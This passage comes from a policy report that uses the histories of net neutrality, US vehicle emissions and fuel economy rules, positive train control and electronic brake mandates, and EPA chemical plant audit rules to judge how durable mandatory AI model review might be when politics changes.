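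This is the strongest evidence that the rules reduce investment, but it is less firm than the paper's summary suggests. The text describes the result as significant at the 5% level, while the results table marks it only at the weaker 10% level. Correcting for a known bias in this type of model gives a similar but less precise estimate, which is not statistically significant. Another version of the model uses political variables, such as support for left-wing parties, to predict which countries adopt rules. It implies a much larger fall in investment, of 43 to 58%, but does not control for events that affected all countries in a given year.

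More than half of the 32 countries adopted their rules in 2015, nearly all under one European Union regulation, so the sample provides fewer than 32 independent tests. Anything else that slowed European fibre construction soon afterwards could be mistaken for an effect of net neutrality. Only Australia and New Zealand never adopted rules, and both governments put large sums into national broadband networks. Briglauer and colleagues code only the United States as withdrawing its rules, so their study provides very little evidence about repeals.

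Economic theory doesn't establish whether net neutrality raises or lowers investment. A provider that can sell priority can earn extra income from its network, which encourages it to invest. But websites pay for priority because ordinary delivery is slow, so a provider that adds capacity may have to charge less for priority. In Briglauer and colleagues' theoretical model, a monopoly provider invests less under net neutrality, while competing providers may invest less or more.

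### Anticipation and other causes

Companies can respond to a rule before it takes effect, which makes any starting date partly arbitrary. The FCC proposed the 2015 rules in 2014, and Trump's election in November 2016 made their repeal likely more than a year before the FCC voted on it. The recovery in spending in 2017 could therefore mean that the rules did little harm, or that providers already expected their repeal. Hooton moved the dates six months in each direction and still found no significant effect, though with similarly wide margins of error. Briglauer and colleagues found no significant effect from announcements.

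Providers had many other reasons to change their spending in these years. In Hooton's regressions, interest rates and differences between industries explain more of the variation in investment than the rules do. Congress cut corporate taxes in the same month that the FCC voted for repeal, so even a clear rise in investment in 2018 would have had at least two plausible causes.

### What the studies leave untested

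The studies mostly test whether providers invest less under net neutrality rules than without them, not whether repeated switching reduces investment. Comparing investment before and after each change is a poor way to measure the effect of switching. Before the 2017 repeal, providers knew that the rules might be removed, and afterwards they knew that the rules might return. If this uncertainty reduced investment by the same amount in both periods, the comparison would not detect it. The earlier study of renewable energy could compare states with and without a past repeal, but FCC rules apply nationwide, so the same comparison isn't possible for net neutrality.

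The classification also created uncertainty because it gave the FCC potential power over prices. Even if nobody changed the rules, providers had to consider how a later commission might use that power. In 2017 the FCC blamed part of the fall in investment on this uncertainty, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Adopts Restoring Internet Freedom Order, Ends Net Neutrality Protections*. The 2015 order combined specific bans with a broad power, and it is impossible to tell from the studies which of them affected investment. A model review law with an open-ended power to block releases would raise the same difficulty.

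Building networks also differs greatly from testing a product for danger. Providers can sell fibre connections whether or not net neutrality applies, so a fibre line keeps most of its value after a repeal, unlike a test that only a regulator wants. The rules mainly forbid certain conduct, and complying with them takes little specialised equipment or staff. Even strong evidence that net neutrality had no effect on fibre investment would not show that AI developers would keep testing after a repeal.

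A safety problem might not appear in investment figures. Van Schewick describes how Verizon slowed the mobile connection that firefighters were using to coordinate during a huge Californian wildfire in the summer of 2018, soon after the federal repeal took effect. The slowdown would not have appeared in a count of fibre lines, though one incident cannot show that the repeal was responsible.

### How far to believe companies' investment claims

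In January 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FCC that the 2017 repeal had enabled more broadband investment. A year later, the industry groups that had won in the Sixth Circuit said the decision would "lead to more investment", according to NRTC's *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FCC's Title II Order*. The evidence that repeal helps investment is even thinner than the evidence that the rules hurt it, because Hooton's data end about three months after the repeal took effect and Briglauer and colleagues' data include only one country that withdrew its rules.

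The warnings about the rules may have been partly right, since a moderate reduction in fibre construction is consistent with the OECD study. But the industry's own totals show no collapse after 2015, and supporters of net neutrality have no better proof that the rules increased investment. A prediction of "more investment" is almost impossible to disprove because it gives no amount, date or baseline.

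Governments should therefore give little weight to an AI developer's general claim that mandatory review would reduce its investment, or that its safety testing would continue after a repeal. A developer could make either claim testable by publishing its current testing budget and staff numbers before the decision, along with how much it expects them to change and by when.

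## Car emissions standards: investments made for rules that were then withdrawn

Federal emissions rules pushed carmakers towards investments such as electric models and the battery plants to supply them, which are much harder to reuse than a fibre line. Since 2012, four successive administrations have tightened or loosened those rules, and in February 2026 the EPA abolished its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. Carmakers have published write-offs of tens of billions of dollars, whereas the broadband dispute never produced published figures for losses. It is much harder to work out how much of the carmakers' loss the policy reversal caused.

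### The federal rules from 2012 to 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets fuel economy standards for new cars under a 1975 energy law, while the EPA based its greenhouse gas standards for them on the Clean Air Act, as Canis explains in *Vehicle Fuel Economy and Greenhouse Gas Standards*. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and all its later greenhouse gas standards for vehicles depended on that finding.

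The dates in the table come from Harvard EELP, the environmental and energy law programme at Harvard Law School.

| Final rule | Required improvement | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 (Obama) | About 5% a year, up to model year 2025 | Trump's agencies replaced it in April 2020 |
| April 2020 (Trump) | 1.5% a year, up to model year 2026 | Biden's EPA replaced its emissions limits after 20 months |
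| December 2021 (Biden) | 5 to 10% a year for model years 2023 to 2026 | Trump's EPA repealed it in February 2026 |
| March 2024 (Biden) | Tighter limits for model years 2027 to 2032 | Trump's EPA repealed it after 23 months |

The first Trump administration announced in March 2017 that it would reconsider the Obama standards and needed three years to finish a weaker version. Rulemaking procedure therefore delayed the reversal but did not prevent it.

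The 2026 repeal went further than the 2020 rule because it removed the legal basis for any greenhouse gas standard. The EPA withdrew its 2009 finding and argues that the Clean Air Act never authorised it to regulate these emissions from new vehicles. If the courts agree, a later president will need a new law to bring the limits back. Massachusetts, California and other states challenged the decision in March, and the case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

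Fuel economy standards survived in a weaker form because the 1975 law requires NHTSA to set them. KSL's *US finalizes new lower fuel economy standards in boost for gas-powered vehicles* reports that in September 2026 the agency lowered the average for model year 2031 from 50.4 miles per gallon to 34.9. Carmakers are still legally required to meet the standards, but a budget package that Congress passed in July 2025 ended the fines for missing them (Mexico Business News' *Ford Resets EV Strategy After US$19.5 Billion Writedown* describes this as a freeze on penalties). Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, so the usual 60-vote threshold did not protect the statute.

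### Why long product cycles make reversals expensive

A carmaker chooses a vehicle's engine or battery, and often the factory that will build it, years before the first sale. Suppose a company started work in early 2020 on a model that took four years to develop. It would have planned for the Obama standards. The Trump administration issued a weaker rule within months, and the Biden administration issued a stricter one the following year. The car would have gone on sale in 2024, and by 2026 the federal government had withdrawn its greenhouse gas limits.

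The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main trade group, told the EPA in its *Comments on Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding and Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards* (2025) that each swing in policy "puts billions of dollars of capital investment at risk". It warned that a complete repeal could make future swings even larger.

Electric cars increase the risk because they need different factories. James Rubenstein, a geographer who studies the car industry, told Reuters that companies could not practically turn an engine plant into a battery plant, so they had to build new ones. Companies can recover part of that money. Ford, General Motors (GM) and their partners plan to use some battery capacity for energy storage, which data centres increasingly need.

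Reversals also treat companies differently depending on how early they complied. When the Biden administration wanted to tighten fuel economy standards in 2021, NHTSA noted that the law's lead-time requirements ruled out any change before model year 2024. Companies have no similar protection when a standard is loosened. NHTSA's final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), changes the standards as far back as model year 2022, and EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) also covers vehicles already built. Companies that spent money to meet those standards on time don't get it back, and competitors that fell short no longer have to catch up.

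The repeal also removed the EPA's credit system, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*. Companies that beat the greenhouse gas standards had earned credits, which they could save for later years or sell to companies that fell short. The Alliance said that manufacturers with a full range of cars had on average missed their targets since 2016 and generally relied on saved or purchased credits. Companies still holding credits in 2026 lost an asset they had earned by complying early.

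### The agreements with California

During the first rollback, some carmakers found a partial substitute for federal policy. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle standards if the EPA grants a waiver, and other states may adopt them. By June 2020, 14 states and the District of Columbia had done so, and Minnesota, New Mexico and Nevada were drafting rules to do the same. Carmakers therefore risked facing two sets of standards.

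In June 2019, 17 car companies asked President Trump for rules that California could support, because they expected years of lawsuits otherwise. He did not change his plans. In July, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut vehicle emissions by 3.7% a year from model year 2022 to 2026. They could meet up to one percentage point of that with credits for electric vehicles. Volvo had joined by the time California completed the agreements in August 2020.

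The deal was a compromise. Over five years, Trump's rule (improvements of 1.5% a year) would reduce emissions per mile by about 7%, the deal (3.7% a year) by 17%, and the pace of the Obama standards (5% a year) by 23%. Leaving aside the electric vehicle credits, the five companies accepted about two thirds of the difference between Trump's rule and the Obama pace. In return, they got one target for the whole period, regardless of who won the next election.

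GM joined the court case to support the administration's attempt to end California's powers. It withdrew on 23 November 2020, less than three weeks after Biden won the election, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, wrote that she was excited to work with him on electric cars.

The timing of the investment boom suggests that the first rollback did little damage. *How Trump's war on EVs derailed America's auto-factory revival* (Hall, Eckert and Kirkham, 2026), a Reuters investigation, cites industry research showing that US car manufacturing investment from 2019 to 2024 was more than double that of the previous six years. Electric vehicles accounted for all of the growth, and the boom began during Trump's first term.

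California was only partly responsible for these investments. Tesla's share price was soaring, a federal tax credit for buyers was still available, and companies had reason to think that a Democratic president might restore the standards, as Biden soon did. Signing the agreements does not seem to have determined which companies invested, because GM, which did not sign, also invested heavily in electric cars. ICCT (2025), a research organisation that studies clean transport, told the Supreme Court in a brief that private innovation was the main reason for California's strong electric car market in 2022. The case concerned whether fuel producers could challenge the state's rule, so supporters of the rule had an interest in playing down its effect on sales.

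### Why the state's protection failed in 2025

California's standards gave companies less certainty than they seemed to, because they depended on federal permission. In December 2024 the EPA granted a waiver for a rule requiring all new cars sold in the state to be zero-emission by 2035. States with about 30% of the US car market had also adopted the rule.

In February 2025 the new head of the EPA sent that waiver and two others, for trucks, to Congress. Congress cancelled all three under the Congressional Review Act, despite official advice that the Act did not apply. Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June. The EPA had granted one of the truck waivers in March 2023, so companies had been planning around it for more than two years.

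California and ten other states sued the same day, and while the case continues, California is letting manufacturers follow its older standards. Those standards may not last either, because in June 2026 the EPA submitted four more of its past approvals to Congress, including one for greenhouse gas standards from 2009. Harvard EELP's assessment is that cancelling these approvals would effectively end greenhouse gas regulation of vehicles in California and the states that follow it. The Justice Department is also suing California, arguing that the 1975 fuel economy law overrides the state's carbon dioxide limits.

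Companies may try to get out of their promises once the regulator loses its power, as truck makers did with a separate agreement in California. In July 2023 manufacturers agreed to meet the state's targets for zero-emission trucks. In exchange, California relaxed its limits on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, and gave them more time to comply. In August 2025, two months after Congress cancelled the waivers, Daimler, Volvo, Paccar and International sued to get out of the deal. California then sued them for breaking it, but a federal judge temporarily barred the state from trying to enforce it.

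The truck makers had received something valuable for their promise and still tried to back out when the political balance changed. The 2019 car agreements were never tested in this way, because a friendlier administration took office five months after California completed them. An AI developer's agreement with a state would be more secure in one respect, because state AI laws do not need a federal waiver, although Congress could override them.

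### The write-downs of 2025 and 2026

On 15 December 2025, Ford announced a $19.5 billion charge, the largest known by an American carmaker in this episode. It also stopped making the electric version of its F-150 pickup. Daily Sabah's *Ford to take $19.5B hit as it overhauls loss-making EV segment* breaks the total down into about $8.5 billion for cancelled models, $6 billion for ending a battery venture with the South Korean company SK On, and $5 billion for other programme costs.

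Ford blamed weak demand, high costs and regulatory changes for its decision to scale back electric vehicles, according to IndustryWeek's *Ford Scales Back EV Ambitions, Forecasts $19.5 Billion Write-Down*. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, called the decision "customer-driven". He later told Reuters that watching sales plummet after the tax credit expired "was really the impetus for us to make the call". Months before the write-down, he had predicted that ending the credit would halve the American electric car market, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Ford CEO Jim Farley said Trump would halve the EV market*.

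GM took a $6 billion charge for cutting its production of electric cars and batteries (Autohaus' *Schlechtes E-Auto-Geschäft*). Its battery venture with LG stopped work at a $2.3 billion plant in Ohio, citing slow electric car sales. The venture laid off about 480 people indefinitely and sent another 850 home for months. Honda cancelled the Acura RSX, an electric car it had planned to build in Ohio, shortly before its official debut. The company cited unfavourable conditions for electric vehicles (Dnistran's *All The EVs That Got Canceled Or Delayed In 2025 And 2026*).

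Carmakers worldwide, including Ford, GM, Stellantis and Volkswagen, had recorded $55 billion in such charges by early 2026, according to *西方发起第二轮纯电竞争* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Huxiu cautions that the total consists mainly of reduced asset values, cancelled projects, compensation to suppliers and restructuring, so it is not the amount they lost selling electric cars.

The companies could afford these losses, but the workers they laid off had no similar financial protection. Ford raised its 2025 profit forecast in the same announcement, and its shares rose slightly. In October 2026, GM expected an adjusted operating profit of $14.5 billion to $15.5 billion for the year and approved a $20 billion share buyback, according to *GM narrows 2026 EBIT guidance, approves $20bn share repurchase* (Vimal, 2026).

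### Separating the rules from demand, subsidies and tariffs

Demand was already disappointing before Trump returned to office. Hall and colleagues analysed data from the research firm Atlas Public Policy, which put new investment announcements at $55 billion in 2023 and about $6.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure was 29% of the 2024 figure, which implies about $22 billion for 2024. Announcements therefore fell by roughly 60% from 2023 to 2024, while Biden was still president and his standards were in force. Some companies may have held back because they expected Trump to win, and others had finished announcing the plants they needed. But the repeal cannot explain the whole decline.

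The loss of the subsidy had the most visible effect. Buyers could claim a federal tax credit of $7,500 until 30 September 2025, and US electric car sales fell by about 40% in November. That one month's figure probably overstates the lasting damage, because some people will have bought early to get the credit. Still, Farley's account suggests that the end of the credit was the trigger, and no executive has similarly described the emissions repeal as the trigger.

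Ford's write-down also came two months before the EPA completed its repeal, though well after the government had made its intentions clear. Between June and September 2025, the government ended the California waivers, the fuel economy fines and the tax credit, and the EPA proposed to abolish its limits. Because these changes came so close together, sales figures alone cannot show the effect of each one.

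The loss of the subsidy and the withdrawal of the standards probably worked together. Losing the subsidy gave carmakers a reason to sell fewer electric cars. Strict standards would have forced them to keep making many of them anyway, perhaps at a loss, or to buy credits from competitors. Once the fines were gone and the standards were being withdrawn, they could cancel the models instead. On this reading, the rule changes did more to let carmakers respond to falling demand than to cause it.

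The effect of tariffs is harder to determine because no category in Ford's charge shows their cost separately. Tariffs may even have reduced some losses, because companies trying to avoid them have moved production from abroad into American plants with spare capacity. The global total also includes losses unrelated to US policy. Huxiu attributes the European companies' cutbacks to European carbon rules and competition from Chinese manufacturers.

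In Trump's first term, the federal standards became weaker, but the tax credit remained, several states kept their own rules, and investment grew. In his second term, companies lost all of these supports within months and cancelled nearly $20 billion of projects in 2025 alone. This suggests that companies are more likely to keep investing after a reversal if they still have other reasons to do so, although the market for electric cars had also changed between the two terms.

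About 87% of the planned investment was in states that Trump won in 2024, but the factories and jobs were not enough to save the subsidy. Supporters of a policy often hope that such investment will create local defenders for it.

### Planning for rules that may return

After the EPA announced the repeal of the limits in February 2026, investors warned of "stop-start" planning and a "whiplash effect" if the next administration restored them. Jessop (2026), in *Investors*, quotes fund managers who specialise in sustainable or shareholder-activist investing, so most of them had opposed the repeal for other reasons. None estimated how much investment the uncertainty would prevent.

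Jonathan Pragel of Calvert, an investment firm, said that it would be very expensive for companies to dismantle their systems for measuring and reporting emissions and then rebuild them under a later government. His remark bears directly on safety testing. The repeal ended the duty to measure and report greenhouse gases, but carmakers still have to run fuel economy and air pollution tests in the same laboratories, and Europe requires emissions data as well. BMW said that as a global company it might not notice much difference. Most large manufacturers will probably keep most of this testing, for reasons that have little to do with the EPA. Nobody has published figures on whether they have cut it.

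The trade group's statements deserve at least as much caution, because its position has changed with the government's. The Alliance once told a court that the limits up to model year 2026 would "challenge the industry" but contained important flexibilities, The Washington Times reported. In 2024 it asked to join a lawsuit to support the EPA's even stricter limits for later years. By September 2025 it called those limits "simply not achievable", and a year later it praised the weaker fuel economy rule. It had some good reasons to change its view, since Congress had ended the tax credit in the meantime, but a regulator in 2024 could not have relied on its continued support.

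Even so, the Alliance wanted the EPA to set revised, achievable greenhouse gas standards as a backstop, and suggested keeping those of a recent model year until the agency could write new ones. Carmakers wanted this because, without a moderate rule in place, Biden's limits would return at once if a court overturned the repeal. The EPA repealed the standards without providing the backstop.

In 2026, a group of young people asked a federal court to suspend the repeal while their case against it continued. The Alliance replied in June that this would have "disastrous consequences". It warned that manufacturers might have to restrict sales of petrol cars to comply, according to Guillén (2026) in *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*. The Alliance has a strong incentive to exaggerate, but companies that have cancelled electric models have fewer ways to meet the old limits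 than they had in 2024. A reversal can therefore make the original rule harder to restore, even if a court finds that the government had no right to withdraw it.

Carmakers have kept some electric models in their plans. Ford is still converting a Kentucky factory to build an electric pickup with a base price of $28,350, with deliveries due in autumn 2027, and GM has brought back its small electric Bolt. These cheaper vehicles have a better chance of selling without a subsidy or a mandate than the large electric trucks that Ford abandoned.

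## Train safety technology: a statute that lasted and a rule that did not

Railroads allow a closer comparison of statutes and agency rules than carmakers do, because the same companies faced a safety mandate of each kind in the same years. In 2008 Congress required positive train control, which automatically stops a train before certain collisions and derailments. The mandate lasted through three presidencies, and railroads finished installing the system in 2020, five years late. In 2015 the Transportation Department issued a rule requiring electronic brakes on trains that carry large amounts of flammable liquid. The department repealed the requirement in 2018, more than two years before any railroad had to comply.

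### Positive train control

Positive train control uses signals and sensors along the track to send speed limits and stopping points to equipment in the locomotive, which brakes the train if the engineer ignores them. After a 2005 collision released chlorine gas and killed nine people, Congress was considering a bill to require these systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train and a freight train collided head-on in Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. The commuter train's engineer had missed a red signal, apparently while texting. The bill became law 34 days after the Chatsworth collision and covered lines with regular passenger trains and busy freight lines that carry toxic gases.

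The expected safety benefits were small compared with the cost. In 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, told Congress that the system would cost more than it saved in accidents. In 2009 it estimated that the equipment would cost over $10 billion and maintenance another $850 million a year, while preventing accidents would save $90 million a year. It later estimated the full cost at about $14 billion, nearly as much as US railroads invest in a year. A more advanced system could also have helped railroads run more trains and save fuel. The railroads chose a simpler one that satisfied the law but offered them little commercial benefit, partly because the deadline left too little time for anything else.

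### More time but no repeal

The law set a deadline of 31 December 2015. Both houses of Congress considered postponing it in 2012, and one House bill would also have let railroads use other safety measures on lines without passenger trains. The final transport law that year left the mandate unchanged.

By autumn 2015 most railroads were going to miss the deadline. They planned to stop running trains rather than pay fines, according to WGBH's *Few railroads on track to meet end of year safety deadline* (2015). Industry leaders said an orderly shutdown would take eight weeks, so Congress had to act by the end of October. On 29 October it extended the deadline to the end of 2018, and railroads that had installed all their equipment and obtained radio frequencies by then could apply for up to two more years.

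The industry got almost exactly what it had asked for. METRO Magazine reported that the head of the Association of American Railroads, the freight companies' trade group, had said the companies needed until the end of 2018 to install the equipment and until the end of 2020 to test it. Railroads and their customers wrote to Congress as the PTC Extension Coalition and said they supported full implementation.

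The table shows how much of the required network had a working system. The 2016 and 2018 figures come from *Feds*, an article on the website Railfanning that reports government data. The mid-2019 figure comes from the Federal Railroad Administration's Senate testimony, *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019), and the end-of-2019 figure comes from the agency's February update (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020).

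| Date | Route miles with a working system | Share of required miles |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 10,163 | 18% |
| End of 2018 | 45,933 | 79% |
| June 2019 | about 50,300 | 87% |
| End of 2019 | about 55,900 | 96% |
| 29 December 2020 | 57,536 | 100% |

Two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the work was complete. Nearly all railroads had needed the two-year extension, according to GAO, but they kept to the timetable they had proposed in 2015. A legal deadline and fines backed that promise, unlike the promises AI developers made in 2023.

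Railroads spent much of the money long before the system was running. By the end of 2016, CSX had spent $1.8 billion of an expected $2.4 billion, and Union Pacific $2.3 billion of $2.9 billion. These two companies, among the largest freight railroads, had therefore paid at least three quarters of their expected costs when President Trump took office in January 2017, and repeal would have saved them little.

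The delay probably led to deaths. Fatal Amtrak accidents happened in Washington state in December 2017 and in South Carolina in February 2018, on lines where railroads were still installing the system. If Congress had kept the 2015 deadline, both lines would have needed a working system before the accidents.

### The electronic brake rule

On an ordinary freight train, the signal to brake travels through an air pipe from one car to the next, so the cars at the front slow down before those behind them. With electronically controlled brakes, the signal travels through a cable and every car brakes at once, so the train stops sooner and fewer cars should pile up if it derails.

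The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), another part of the Transportation Department, required these brakes in May 2015 after a series of oil train accidents. The worst killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Canada, in 2013. The rule applied to trains with at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid travelling faster than 30 miles per hour. Oil trains had to comply by January 2021 and ethanol trains by May 2023.

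Rail and oil companies sued, and the Association of American Railroads appealed to the department, which rejected the appeal. In the FAST Act, a transport law that President Obama signed in December 2015, Congress then ordered physical tests of the brakes and a new economic analysis. The department had to repeal the requirement unless the analysis showed that the benefits exceeded the costs.

| Estimate over 20 years | 2015 analysis | 2017 analysis |
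|---|---|---|
| Cost | $493 million | $376 million to $492 million |
| Railroads' own savings, such as fuel | $254 million | $83 million to $120 million |
| All benefits | $470 million to $1.1 billion | $131 million to $198 million |

GAO's *Train Braking* (2016) gives the 2015 cost and the railroads' savings, and an Associated Press (AP) investigation published by Claims Journal (2018) gives the range for all benefits. The revised figures come from PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2017), which discounts future costs and benefits by 7% a year. The AP reports revised benefits of $131 million to $374 million, but the upper figure is not discounted.

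Even in the 2015 analysis, the lowest estimate of the benefits was below the cost. By 2017 the department had cut the expected fuel savings from 2.5% to 1%, and its tests had shown a smaller safety improvement than it had assumed for the original rule. The department also expected less traffic. It had originally forecast about a million carloads of crude oil in 2021, but shipments had peaked at 540,000 in 2014 and fallen to about 210,000 by 2017.

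### The dispute over the revised figures

In December 2018, three months after the repeal, the AP revealed that the department had left the most common type of derailment out of its analysis. In these derailments, spilled and burning fuel damages property but does not cause mass casualties. Preventing that damage would have been worth $48 million to $117 million. The department admitted the mistake but said that costs still exceeded benefits in every scenario. Its table supports this, because the smallest gap between costs and benefits, about $139 million before discounting, is larger than the $117 million upper estimate of the omitted benefits.

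Environmental groups had already appealed to the department in October 2018. Their objections, reprinted in Earthjustice's *Failure to Act on Pending Administrative Appeal of Trump Administration Rule* (2023), were partly about procedure. The public had only about two weeks to comment on the new analysis, and an expert review of the brake tests came out after the comment period ended. The groups also argued that the forecasts were out of date because oil traffic was rising again. That argument is weaker, because in the department's table, heavier traffic means more trains need the brakes, and the extra cost exceeds the extra benefit. Earthjustice, however, says the department had conceded that more traffic could make the brakes worthwhile.

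The railroads thought even the original analysis was far too favourable to the brakes. Their trade association estimated the cost at $3 billion, six times the department's figure, mainly because it assumed that railroads would need to equip 20,000 locomotives instead of about 2,500. It argued that companies move locomotives around their networks and cannot reserve some for oil trains. Six of the eight outside experts who discussed this with GAO thought that railroads could run a separate fleet.

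Better data might have settled some of these questions. Five of the seven largest railroads had used the brakes and all five called them unreliable, but only two gave GAO extensive data. The FRA had let some railroads run trains with these brakes farther between inspections if they reported the results, but FRA officials told GAO they had received no results.

The National Academy of Sciences declined to run the physical tests, which it estimated would cost more than $100 million, so the department did the testing and the academy reviewed it. The academy still could not reach a firm conclusion about how the brakes performed in emergencies, according to Transportation Today's *Department of Transportation rescinds electronically controlled pneumatic brake mandate for train cars*. This uncertainty counted against the rule because, under the FAST Act, the requirement could survive only if the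 department showed that it was worth the cost.

A similar clause would be dangerous for model review. Much of the benefit of testing comes from preventing accidents, and prevented accidents are hard to count. Developers also hold most of the information about their models, so a government that had to prove the value of review every few years would depend on data from companies that might want review to end.

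### What railroads had installed by the repeal

PHMSA repealed the requirement on 25 September 2018, with immediate effect. It did not ask for public comment because it believed the FAST Act required the repeal once the analysis had failed to justify the brakes. In *Hazardous Materials* (2018), PHMSA conceded that the decision would "modestly reduce future safety performance".

Railroads had installed few electronic brakes by the last available count, in June 2016. Only one of the seven largest was still running trains with them, and four others had tried them and stopped. Companies may have equipped some trains over the next two years, but they had little reason to hurry because the first deadline was in 2021 and an ongoing review could end the requirement. The repeal also cancelled a duty on some tank car owners to report how many of their cars had the brakes or were ready for them, which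 removed one way to track installation.

Railroads may still install the brakes voluntarily, but a change of president did not restore the requirement. The Biden administration had still not answered the 2018 appeal two years into its term, when a freight train carrying hazardous materials derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Earthjustice acknowledged that the repealed rule might not have covered that train.

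### How much the statute explains

The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that only Congress could repeal the positive train control requirement, whereas an agency could repeal the brake rule. The estimated costs and benefits partly support this. The department estimated in 2017 that the brakes would return between a third and two fifths of their cost. Positive train control looked much worse. The FRA estimated in 2009 that its maintenance alone would cost more than nine times as much each year as the accidents it prevented. It would almost certainly have failed the cost-benefit test that ended the brake rule, and it survived partly because the 2008 law required installation whether or not the benefits exceeded the costs.

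The railroads' lobbying also fits this explanation. They asked Congress only for more time on positive train control, but their trade association wanted the Transportation Department to withdraw the brake rule altogether, as Vantuono reports in *AAR to DOT*. They may have asked for what they thought they could get, but by then they had also spent billions on positive train control and mostly given up on the brake technology.

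Positive train control also shows that details an agency controls are easier to weaken, even when the main duty is in a statute. Congress fixed some parts of the mandate and left others to the FRA, so the two can be compared with the technology and public attention held constant. After a Senate bill to exempt about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles of track failed, the FRA made much the same change by rule in 2012. It also gave smaller railroads until 2020 to equip their locomotives. The main deadline, which was in the statute, stayed in place until Congress moved it.

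However, political support seems to have mattered at least as much as legal form. Congress ordered the review that ended the brake rule only five weeks after extending the deadline for positive train control, so the same Congress and president kept one mandate and put the other at risk. Without the FAST Act, the Trump administration could still have tried to repeal the brake rule, but it would have had to take public comments on the repeal and defend its reasons in court.

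Public attention probably explains some of that difference in support. Positive train control protects passengers, and fatal crashes kept it in the news. In May 2015, five months before Congress extended the deadline, an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people. Federal investigators concluded that the system would have prevented the derailment. The worst oil train disaster happened in Canada, and oil train traffic in the United States was falling by the time Congress ordered the review.

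Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the statute from the effects of public attention and money already spent, since all three favoured positive train control. The comparison therefore cannot show how much a statute would improve model review's chances of surviving. It does show that an expensive safety mandate can outlast a change of party and years of industry pressure, and that a statute does not guarantee prompt compliance. A five-year delay would do more harm to model review than to train control, because developers replace frontier models within months.

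## Chemical plants: what happens to audits and testing when the duty stops

Model review would mostly require companies to test, audit and report, so three federal decisions about chemical plants and other industrial sites are a closer comparison than electronic brakes, which are equipment. In 2019 the EPA repealed a duty to hire outside auditors, and for five months in 2020 it stopped penalising missed pollution tests. In 2023 Congress let an anti-terrorism programme for chemical sites expire.

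### Outside audits that no plant has had to commission

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to make rules that prevent accidental releases of dangerous chemicals. Under a 1996 rule, plants that hold more than a set amount of a listed chemical must file a risk management plan, and all but the lowest-risk ones must audit their own compliance every three years. About 11,500 facilities were registered under the rule in 2023, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency's latest proposal to change it.

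On 13 January 2017, a week before President Trump first took office, the EPA published amendments that went further. After an accident, a plant would have to hire an outside auditor and find the root cause. Paper, oil and chemical plants would also have to study safer technologies, such as replacing a toxic chemical with a milder one. An industry coalition petitioned against the amendments in February, and the new administration postponed them.

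In August 2018, in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*, a federal appeals court struck down the postponement. The court noted that the EPA could still change the requirements themselves if it gave adequate reasons, and in December 2019 the agency repealed most of them. The ruling therefore restored the amendments for 16 months, during which none of the main duties fell due. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the exception was a duty to coordinate emergency plans with local responders, which was due in March 2018.

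The Biden administration brought most of the duties back with a rule published in March 2024. That was five months before the Congressional Review Act's lookback window opened, so the next Congress could not easily cancel the rule. But the rule gave companies three years to comply, and a new administration took office before the main duties applied. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule and asked a court to pause lawsuits against it.

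| Duty | 2017 amendments (due 2021 or 2022) | 2019 | 2024 rule (due May 2027) | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire an outside auditor | After one accident | Repealed | After one accident | Repeal, or require only after two accidents in five years |
| Find an accident's root cause | Yes | Repealed | Yes | No change |
| Study safer technologies | Paper, oil and chemical plants | Repealed | Oil and chemical plants, 662 of which must also adopt a safety measure | New processes only |

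The EPA has required outside audits twice in ten years, but no plant has yet had to commission one under either rule. In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane expected the EPA to finalize its latest proposal before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Opponents will probably sue again. Companies, states or environmental groups have challenged every version, and most of those cases are still pending but inactive, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

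### Whether companies prepared

The EPA does not know how much companies spent preparing for the 2024 duties, and in its proposal it asks them whether they have already incurred any costs. Its estimate of what they would save includes $39.7 million for reading and understanding the 2024 rule, as if they had not yet done so two years after its publication. Some companies probably did prepare, since Spencer Fane advises those that "invested significant resources" to reconsider their compliance programmes and future capital spending, though it gives no amounts.

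Companies had much more reason to postpone some duties than others. The EPA expects its proposal to save roughly $240 million a year, about 70% of it from ending the duty to adopt safer measures. Changing or replacing a refinery unit that uses hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic, can cost up to $900 million. A refinery that expects a repeal would be unwise to start such a project only because of the rule. Outside audits account for only about 3% of the savings, and a plant needs one only after an accident, so plants have little to build in advance.

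But the audits were in the same rule as the expensive duties, and both times a new administration reopened the whole rule. Mandatory AI testing could become just as vulnerable if Congress or an agency combined it with costly duties to redesign models.

### The missing evidence on audits

The EPA has a reasonable argument against the duty to adopt safer technology. It estimates that the reviews and resulting changes would cost $209 million a year at the 662 plants concerned, where accidents cost about $278 million a year. The duty would have to prevent about three quarters of the accident damage to pay for itself. The agency concedes that its accident figure leaves out some kinds of harm.

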